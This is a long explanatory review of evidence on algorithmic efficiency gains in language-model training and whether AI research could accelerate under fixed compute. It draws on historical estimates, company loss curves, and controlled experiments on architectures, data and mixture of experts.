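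Comparing models frequently limits the bias because each discovery is counted only once. When the company compares its 2027 model with the 2026 one, both use the new method, so its growing advantage over the 2025 method no longer counts as progress. Only the growth in compute between two successive models can inflate the figure. If the company compares every model with one old baseline, the inflation accumulates over years. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the total gain since 2017 using both the actual rise in compute and a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the logarithm of the gain is about half as large with constant compute.

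A small bias can still change the conclusion. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, it depends on the logarithms of the gains, and the logarithm of 2.5 is about three quarters of the logarithm of 3.3. If Davidson's invented numbers were typical, an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.4 and still point to acceleration, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, below the threshold of 1. Many of the central estimates are close enough to 1 for this to matter.

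It is also unclear how far Davidson's reply applies to the published estimates. The reply concerns how companies probably measure their own progress, using paired comparisons that outsiders rarely have. Epoch AI notes that public estimates either assume that gains do not depend on scale or rely on too few models to detect whether they do. Davidson therefore wants companies to publish the fixed-compute comparison.

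Another error makes the estimates of r too low. Several of them assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, but the Epoch AI piece's current estimate is nearer tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Because r depends on the logarithm of this rate, that change alone would roughly double r. After weighing both corrections, the piece's author considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before but does not rule it out.

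### Improvements that become findable as compute grows

Davidson's correction deals with discoveries that become more valuable after they are made. Growing compute may also have made the discoveries possible. Forethought suggests that researchers may have been picking the easy improvements at each new, unexplored scale. At fixed compute no new scale opens up, so diminishing returns could be much steeper than the historical record implies.

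Forethought's later notes on scale-dependent algorithms describe this as a set of pools. Each pool contains the improvements that work at a certain level of compute, and it opens when training runs reach that level. Larger runs make improvements both more numerous and easier to find. A new idea usually has to beat an older method that people have tuned for years, and a clumsy first version may lose most of the idea's advantage. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would now be obviously better than an LSTM, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. At small scale, where a good version has only a slight advantage, a poor one could look worthless.

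A plateau is not necessarily bad for efficiency research, even with these pools. Progress at the old, small scales was slower than people thought, which suggests slower progress on a plateau. But if each level of compute has its own pool, the small pools of the past are weak evidence of the size of the next one. If a plateau began soon after a large jump in compute, researchers would have a mostly unexplored pool. Returns could then be high for some years and fall as the pool empties. The historical average of r would be a poor guide to either period.

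The better small experiments predict the results of large ones, the less discovery depends on scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Epoch AI adds that training on human feedback and training a model to reason would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. Someone could have thought of either idea earlier, but they would have needed a larger model to confirm that it worked.

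Fixed compute may limit research less if small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Efficiency gains also reduce the compute needed for every later experiment, so a laboratory with fixed hardware can run more experiments of a given size each year. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They think further research could produce better ways of extrapolating from small runs.

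Some thresholds may also depend on how good the model is rather than how many operations went into it. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, for example, a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Better data or a better training method could lift a model over such a threshold without more compute. If idea B's advantage grew with effective compute rather than raw compute, the 39-fold rise could come from other efficiency gains. That would take about six years at the fixed-compute rate derived from Gundlach and colleagues, one doubling every 13 months, so a plateau in compute would delay B but not rule it out.

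Forethought allowed for these arguments by lowering its best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed. It put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under those conditions at 30 to 60 percent. These estimates are judgments, and the range for r still includes the threshold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experiments are now the best source of better evidence. For example, Epoch AI suggests observing how software progress changes when researchers have less compute.

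### Scarcity and the direction of research

Many people expect a shortage of compute to speed up algorithmic progress, because it gives researchers more reason to look for better algorithms. The idea goes back to the economist John Hicks, who argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. When compute is fixed, the price of more compute is in effect unlimited, so by Hicks's argument researchers would shift their effort towards efficiency.

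Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) weighs the incentive Hicks described against an opposing one. When an input is scarce, what it produces is more valuable, which encourages inventors to raise that input's productivity. But an invention also earns more when there is more of the input for it to improve. In Acemoglu's model, the scarcity incentive is stronger when the inputs are complements, and the abundance incentive is stronger when they are substitutes.

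AI companies that spend more on compute have more to gain from efficiency research. A method that halves the cost of computation saves $5 billion for a company that spends $10 billion on compute, and $50 million for one that spends $100 million. The biggest spenders therefore already have a strong incentive to do this research. A shortage changes what else they could do with their money, but it doesn't create the incentive.

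*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) shows that scarcity of an input increases total innovation if new technology lowers the value of an extra unit of that input, and reduces it if the technology raises that value. For AI, let A be algorithmic efficiency, C compute, and V(AC) the value of the resulting model. A 1 percent gain in efficiency is worth about 0.01 × AC × V′(AC). Under Acemoglu's condition, scarce compute encourages efficiency research if this amount falls as C grows, and discourages it if the amount rises.

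Whether scarce compute strengthens a laboratory's incentive to do efficiency research depends on what the laboratory wants. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that an agent's time horizon grows roughly as effective compute to the power 0.45. If a model's value is proportional to its time horizon, a given percentage gain in efficiency is worth more to a laboratory with more compute, so scarcity weakens the incentive. If each tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same value, the gain is worth the same however much compute a laboratory has. Scarcity strengthens the incentive when a laboratory has to reach a fixed standard, such as matching a rival's existing product, and lacks the compute to do so with its present methods. Restricted laboratories trying to catch up are often in this position.

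Total progress can fall even when scarcity redirects effort to efficiency research. Suppose that a laboratory has accumulated two years' worth of research at its current rate, that r is 1 and that compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Another year of research raises efficiency 1.5-fold, so effective compute grows 3.75-fold. Suppose instead that compute stops growing and the laboratory responds by doubling its efficiency research. Efficiency then doubles over the year, which an observer could fairly describe as innovation induced by scarcity, but effective compute also only doubles. To keep up the old pace, the laboratory would have to increase its research effort 5.5-fold.

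That calculation overstates the returns to research because it ignores experiment compute and duplicated work. If the extra researchers come from projects that would have given models new abilities, the laboratory also loses progress that efficiency gains cannot replace.

Compute scarcity can add to progress if it pushes laboratories to make simple efficiency improvements they had neglected because waiting for more compute was easier. This gain would happen only once. Epoch AI doubts that many large improvements of this kind remain, since developers would probably have found them already. Export controls on Chinese laboratories offer a partial test, but if efficiency work increased after the controls, it would still be unclear how much of it would have happened anyway.

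Automated researchers could change the balance between labour and compute far more than redirected human effort could. Forethought argues that the trend Sutton described arose while compute grew exponentially and the number of researchers grew much more slowly. If AI systems supplied rapidly growing research labour on a fixed stock of chips, labour-intensive methods would become more competitive. Researchers could put more work into fine-tuning, prompting and the software around a model, which need little compute. Forethought even considers a return to designing AI systems explicitly, as researchers did before machine learning dominated the field.

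## What the historical record of model training shows

Any estimate of r needs a figure for how fast training efficiency has improved. Most of these figures come from observational studies, in which researchers compare existing models to work out how much less compute the newer ones needed for the same performance.

### Estimating efficiency from published models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected scores for more than 400 language models on three standard text datasets, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. For about 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text.

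Their method starts from the Hoffmann loss formula and assumes that better methods make every parameter and every token count for more each year:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y−Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y−Y₀))

Y is the year a model appeared, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are rates of progress. The researchers fitted a and b to the losses of all the models together. Since training compute is 6ND, efficiency grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. They found a halving time of about eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14. Efficiency therefore grew 2.8-fold each year (interval 1.8 to 5.3), a figure that later authors usually round to three. Growth in compute contributed more than efficiency did to the improvement over the period.

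The formula treats progress as the same at every scale. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of it by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The version they chose explained about 91 percent of the variation. Versions with different scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time, explained 88 to 91 percent. A scale-dependent improvement changes the exponent, so these data cannot show whether the eight-month figure would have held if compute had stayed fixed.

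Older fields of computing allow a cleaner comparison because old programs still run. Ho and colleagues describe a test of SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Solvers from 2019 running on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. Twenty years of better algorithms therefore helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. However, the developers of the 2019 solvers had modern computers for testing, and the comparison doesn't show whether they could have found the same algorithms without those computers.

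### When compute and methods improve together

Language models got larger and better designed over the same years, so the overall trend cannot show how much each change contributed. Statistical estimates separate the two effects by comparing large and small models from the same date, which assumes that everyone's methods were equally good at the time. Parker Whitfill, a co-author of the time-horizon forecast, objected in 2025 that this assumption is false. Some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others, and those laboratories may also have more or less compute than the rest.

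Suppose that at any given date a laboratory's efficiency varies with its compute to the power k. Let g be the true growth rate of efficiency, ĝ the estimate and c the growth rate of compute, all in logarithms. Then

g = (1 + k)ĝ + kc

For example, suppose that a study finds a threefold yearly gain while compute grows fourfold a year.

| Methods of a laboratory with ten times its contemporaries' compute | k | True yearly efficiency gain |
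|---|---|---|
| Twice as efficient | 0.3 | 6.3-fold |
| Equally efficient | 0 | 3-fold |
| Half as efficient | −0.3 | 1.4-fold |

If the laboratories that use the most compute also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute and underestimates progress. If compute-poor laboratories work harder on efficiency, the fit overestimates progress. Modest differences between laboratories are enough to change the estimate substantially. Epoch AI reports Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than one published estimate, and the Epoch AI author, who co-wrote that estimate, calls this potentially devastating.

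The error bars on the estimates of pretraining efficiency gains that Epoch AI gathered in 2026 together span about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some studies choose a level of performance and fit a trend to the training compute of successive models that reached it. Each trend usually relies on a handful of models, and one implied a gain of 30,000-fold a year. Other studies, such as the one by Ho and colleagues, fit a formula to all the data, so their estimates depend on the formula being right. Both methods require each model's training compute, which companies often keep secret, and neither fully captures improvements in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining.

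Epoch AI still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold a year, because very different methods are consistent with fast rates. In one direct comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. The Epoch AI author's best guess of tenfold a year is harder to believe over long periods. It would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design.

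Better training data may explain much of that gap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) also attribute more of the gain to data than to model design, based on small-scale experiments. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year before its review although training compute grew little. Better data can explain that improvement, while changes whose benefit grows with scale cannot easily do so.

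### How much compute an innovation takes to develop

When compute stops growing, efficiency research also depends on how much compute it takes to find an improvement. Observational studies of finished models don't measure this. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to measure it in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. For each one, he added up the operations in all the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

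| Innovation | What it does | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Replaces the LSTM design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps a network's internal values in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training state over many chips | Negligible | 50 |

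The experiments behind the Transformer would take a single H100 about 11 hours at full speed. Nine of the 36 innovations, including ZeRO, needed almost no operations, because they do the same mathematics faster and researchers don't have to train a model to confirm the result. But some of these need many chips at once, so limits on operations and limits on hardware would block different research.

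Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit under various compute caps. A cap on total operations equal to the compute that trained GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. The count overstates the effect of the eight-chip cap because researchers could run the same chips for longer. Eight H100s at full speed for a year would perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, close to the number used to train GPT-3.

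Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number needed grew 2.5-fold a year (confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the computing power of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the growth came from higher spending as well as cheaper chips. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although they are only a hundredth to a tenth of what the leading models of 2025 used.

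At that rate, a fixed compute budget that covers the median innovation today would provide only a tenth of the compute needed in two and a half years. But the trend may reflect how much compute researchers had rather than how much they needed. In Barnett's data, laboratories with more hardware used more operations, and he expects that scarcity would lead laboratories to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

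Barnett's catalogue also leaves out much of the compute used in this research. Papers describe the experiments that worked, and laboratories rarely publish the ones that failed. Leading companies keep many innovations secret, and those may have needed larger experiments. Barnett counted only the first paper on each idea, not the earlier work it built on or later trials at larger scale, and he excluded post-training.

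The count weights every innovation equally, so the half that fits under a cap could account for much more or much less than half of the total gain. The Transformer took little compute to develop, but its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so it would have helped far less if training had stayed at the scale of the original experiments. Barnett suggests that later work should compare the compute used to develop each innovation with its compute-equivalent gain.

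Selection is a more serious problem when the question is what happens if compute plateaus. An idea entered the list only if the developers of a large model had adopted it, so someone with a large budget had already found out which ideas still worked at scale. A restricted group can still learn from those findings while others keep training large models, but if every developer faced the same cap, nobody would be doing that testing. Barnett's evidence is therefore more reassuring for a laboratory under export controls than for a world where everyone is capped.

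### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, Pachocki published part of OpenAI's internal information on the compute, methods and results of its models. The record covers 13 base models (models before post-training), starting with GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 on.

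Cotra and colleagues estimated yearly rates of 0.022 before February 2026 and 0.156 after by fitting two straight lines that meet in that month. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit. The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first, but other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from 4 to 10, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

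Steady growth in compute would not produce such a bend. In the Hoffmann formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the loss above E, so under steady growth the loss falls by less each year as it approaches E. For the fall to speed up, compute or efficiency must have grown faster. The table shows roughly how much faster, assuming a starting loss of 0.9 and that ten times more compute removes 30 percent of the loss above E. The results are only illustrative, because the value of E for OpenAI's code is unknown and the 30 percent rule comes from experiments on web text.

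| Assumed E | Yearly growth in effective compute implied by a fall of 0.022 | Implied by a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 24-fold |

The figures for the earlier period are surprisingly low. The efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, 2.8-fold a year, would have lowered the loss faster than this without any extra compute. One possible reason is that OpenAI used its gains to make models cheaper. A model that matches GPT-4's loss with a tenth of the compute is a large advance in efficiency, but the chart would show no progress. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show whether OpenAI used its gains this way.

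### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

More compute could explain the change without any improvement in methods. If E is close to zero, the new rate requires effective compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, which is slower than training runs usually grow. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could use chips it had already bought for several larger runs in quick succession.

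The same post points to research that had been waiting for a large run. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The writer's default explanation is ordinary human research that was delayed and then combined with spare compute. If so, the gains are real but the steep slope is misleading, because some of the progress belongs to earlier years. METR's two slopes average about 0.05 a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, a little over twice the old rate.

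Better methods or data may also have arrived in 2026 itself. Testing models on OpenAI's code makes gains from training on more code look especially large, because a model trained that way should predict this code better even if it is no better at other text. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as something developers still have to work out.

AI systems may have sped up the research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Its staff were writing code faster and running more experiments, though the company expected overall progress to lag behind those measures. According to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), the share of two- to four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23 percent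 in March to 46 percent in October. The timing fits the later part of the decline better than its start, because models released in February and March depended on research from 2025, when agents could do less.

Part of the bend could be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the figures may not correct for the new way of splitting text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the measurement produced the shape of the curve, though the blog's author doubts it.

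### Anthropic's curve and the capability measures

Anthropic's record, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, begins with Claude 1 in 2023. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may come from the years before, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic had no long pause and has a smoother curve, which gives some support to the idea that delayed work explains much of OpenAI's bend. The curves are also consistent with a smaller acceleration at both companies, which a problem specific to OpenAI could not explain.

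The last three points on Anthropic's chart are unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often far less.

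McCandlish's figure suggests that better models do not always need larger training runs. It is weaker evidence about progress during a compute plateau, because Anthropic's compute for experiments and reinforcement learning was not fixed. A company still depends on compute growth if it trains modest models but finds its methods by running thousands of trials on a growing stock of chips.

Loss also does not reflect gains made after pretraining. Two combined measures of capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in early 2026 to match the bend in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December, researchers at METR tentatively suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, and that improving at this can raise test scores while barely changing the loss.

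If OpenAI did fail to scale up pretraining from 2023 to 2025, that period is probably the closest a leading company has come to a pretraining plateau. Loss improved slowly, and most of the progress came from reinforcement learning and reasoning. Researchers found other ways to improve models when larger pretraining runs were not working, but they had a growing supply of chips, and the full value of the pretraining ideas from those years may have become clear only when larger runs resumed.

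If both companies published the training compute behind each point, outsiders could estimate the compute-equivalent gain from one model to the next. Measuring how much of that gain depends on scale would require the fixed-compute comparison Davidson has asked for.

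## Controlled experiments on which improvements need scale

Controlled experiments can make the comparison Davidson wants on a small scale. Researchers train models with the old and new methods and count the operations each method needs to reach the same result. But academic budgets keep the models tiny. Patel and Han stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of the largest runs today, and Gundlach and colleagues used far less.

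### Swapping the parts of a Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and current components. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, an approach called ablation, and retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). Then they measured how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

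Most of the gains were small. Rotary position encoding, which marks each token's position in the text, was 44 percent more efficient than the encoding in the original Transformer. A newer activation function, which shapes the output of each unit in the network, added 17 percent. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 percent. Normalising the network's internal values before each block of computation instead of after it gave a larger gain of 87 percent.

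These gains do not multiply. When the team reverted four components at once to approximate the 2017 Transformer, the modern version was 1.33 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains predicts about 3.5 times. Including the step from the LSTM to the Transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the experiments found 7.9-fold. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the Model T did because the other parts don't suit the engine. Testing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributed. The team also found that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains than later papers that compare several methods.

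The measurements are not very precise. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, but a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7.

To include methods they had not tested, the researchers took estimates from the literature of 2-fold for mixture of experts, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better tokenization. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a total of about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' historical rate implies about 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

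### Extrapolating the Transformer's lead

The team looked for the missing factor by training Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip several generations old. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a lower target loss. Several years of refinements to the Transformer had shifted its curve but barely changed the slope, which was 0.089 for the 2017 version and 0.093 for the modern one.

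The researchers then extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. At that budget, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer gives a 352-fold gain, correcting the Kaplan rule gives 3.7-fold, and everything else gives 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, a factor of 6.5 below the historical estimate. In logarithms, the first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the total.

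The weak point is the extrapolation from experiments at roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP to the 2023 budget, which is five orders of magnitude larger. On a logarithmic plot, the gain is the horizontal distance between two nearly parallel lines, so a small error in either slope greatly changes the estimated gain when the lines are extended that far.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total gain is to the difference between the slopes, which is only 0.026. Changing that difference by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives total gains from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An error of that size is plausible, since they cite Transformer slopes from 0.092 to 0.106 in the work of Porian and colleagues, a spread of more than half the difference. Their paper is also inconsistent about the total, which its abstract gives as 6,930-fold.

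The test may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues had a similar problem with stochastic gradient descent, an older way of adjusting parameters. It was nearly impossible to scale with large batches of text, but with small batches and a different momentum setting it came within a factor of two of the standard method. Training an LSTM with 10²² FLOP would settle the question, but it would be expensive and the resulting model would be poor.

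The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured progress in every variation the team tried, so their share is more robust than the total. It is reasonable to believe that the Transformer's lead grows with compute, but much less reasonable to rely on the figure of 352.

### Improvements that worked in small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* whether models could keep improving if compute were frozen. They trained small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each and measured compute-equivalent gains by counting training steps.

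| Method | What it does | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps internal values in a stable range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks where tokens stand relative to each other | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares stored data between parallel parts of attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
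| Sparse attention | Lets each token consult only some earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The researchers call the first three methods compute-independent and the last two compute-dependent. They conclude that hardware restrictions can slow progress but not stop it, because a laboratory with little compute can still find and use compute-independent methods.

That conclusion is plausible, but the table supports it less well than the paper suggests. The combined gain of the three "independent" methods fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a gain that shrinks this fast might be worth little in a large model. Training also stopped early; the full-size version of this model needs about 600,000 steps to converge. Stopping early would overstate the benefit of a method that only speeds up the start of training.

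Counting steps also misses the benefit of FlashAttention. It leaves the number of operations about the same, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, which is a real saving for a laboratory short of chips.

The compute-dependent methods drew the sharpest criticism. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) summarised an early version of the study, which he co-authored. He wrote that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which would make a software intelligence explosion harder. Critics replied that the only compute-dependent method in the early experiments was multi-query attention, and that the team had judged it by training loss, which it was not meant to improve.

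Multi-query attention speeds up text generation in a trained model by reducing the data the model stores. As a model generates text, it keeps data about every earlier token and rereads it for each new one. Standard attention keeps a separate set of this data for each of its parallel parts, or heads, whereas multi-query attention keeps one set for all of them. Sanderson and colleagues report in their literature review that the method cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds in its original tests and left training about as fast as before. A training experiment therefore could not show whether its benefit needs scale. Arithmetic is also enough to work out the saving at large scale, because the method divides the stored data by the number of heads.

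The revised version adds sparse attention and the second model size, but similar doubts apply. Sparse attention is mainly useful for very long texts. Its published gain in the larger model, 0.96, is also hard to reconcile with the losses. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the plain model (3.42 against 3.54), so by the study's definition the gain should be at least 1.

The critics' broader objection is that three big ideas, the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention, all first appeared in experiments of roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP. The results that Sanderson and colleagues cite from the original Transformer paper support this. On English-to-German translation, the smaller of the two original Transformers used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and outscored the best earlier system, which used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. That is a more than 20-fold gain in compute efficiency, from a model that one modern chip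 could train in about an hour.

Josephson had answered a similar argument from Davidson by saying that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That may well be true of current research, but it doesn't fit these three historical cases. The three cases are also unrepresentative, because large single advances are probably the easiest to notice in small experiments. The smaller refinements that companies now keep secret could be much harder to predict from small runs.

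### Data against model design

Patel and Han also varied the training data, which neither of these studies did. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection typical of that year, then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text at several levels of compute. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The text collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to choose pages from scrapes of the whole internet.

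Loss is not comparable across models trained on different text, so the researchers used a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Adding the recipe and data effects together explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so neither improvement needed the other to work.

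If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than the 2.8-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from historical models, but still substantial progress at a fixed and very small amount of compute. Most of it came from training data, which Gundlach and colleagues could assess only from the literature. They found there that most historical web datasets are within threefold of each other at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP.

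The two figures for data need not conflict. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection helps small models most, because their capacity is limited, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. The 12-fold gain is therefore a good guide to what a small laboratory could achieve at its own scale, but not to gains at the frontier.

### The dispute over mixture of experts

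Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain, based on comparisons that held the number of experts constant. They left a dedicated study to future work, but other groups had already published studies in which the gain grew with compute.

The most thorough experiments are in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), by Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group. The team trained more than 300 models and measured how much compute an ordinary "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token, needed to match each mixture of experts. Holding the operations per token constant, they varied the share of experts that run for each token from 100 percent down to 0.8 percent. The loss kept falling as the share shrank, at every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the advantage over dense models grew with the budget. Their fitted formula implies that,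 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a dense model needs 2 to 3 times as much compute to match a design that runs about 3 percent of its experts, and that this ratio rises by about 30 percent with each further tenfold increase in compute.

Researchers trained Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model, to test their prediction of a more than 7-fold gain in compute efficiency over dense models at 10²² FLOP. It has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion for each token. They also trained a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens, which took about seven times as much compute. The final losses differed by less than 0.01, and the average benchmark scores were 45.5 for Ling-mini-beta and 44.0 for the dense model. However, the dense model scored higher on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, by 48.0 to 35.7.

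In 2022 Clark and colleagues had found the opposite, that the advantage of mixture of experts faded as models grew. Tian and colleagues attribute this to training every model on the same fixed dataset. A mixture of experts does best with fewer active parameters and more text than a dense model of the same compute budget, so the fixed dataset left it undertrained. In Tian and colleagues' own comparison, the dense model learned faster at first and the mixture of experts caught up only late in training. A researcher with only enough compute for the first part of the run would have wrongly chosen the dense model.

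The size of the effect is still uncertain. Forethought cites another study that puts the gain at 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP. Tian and colleagues think this higher figure comes from differences in set-up, including using the same training settings at every scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines theoretically when extra experts change the slope of the scaling law and when they mainly shift the curve. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) argues that most of these studies keep the rest of the model fixed, so they may miss better overall designs.

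If the gain at 10²² FLOP were 7 instead of 2, the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed would rise from 3,360-fold to nearly 12,000-fold, and scale-dependent changes would account for about 97 percent of its logarithm. This calculation goes somewhat beyond the period Gundlach and colleagues covered, because the finely divided designs that Tian and colleagues tested became common after 2023.

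Gains measured by counting operations may also be unavailable on real hardware. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a scaling law at Amazon to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. When they counted only operations, the sparsest design they considered was always best. But sparser models store more parameters and send more data between chips, so the chips spend more time waiting. On four servers of Nvidia B200 chips running for five days, designs that left more than 96 percent of parameters unused for each token could not complete the operations called for by the rule that counts only operations. The best design for that cluster was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design.

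The best degree of sparsity therefore depends on which resource is scarce. Under a cap on counted operations, a developer with good hardware should make its models very sparse. A laboratory with few chips, or chips with slow connections, would have to use less sparsity and would get less than the published gain.

### Research that makes more compute usable

Patel and Han think model design contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, and they warn against reading their result as proof that design hardly mattered. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory, or become impossibly slow. An improvement that prevents these problems may produce no measurable gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

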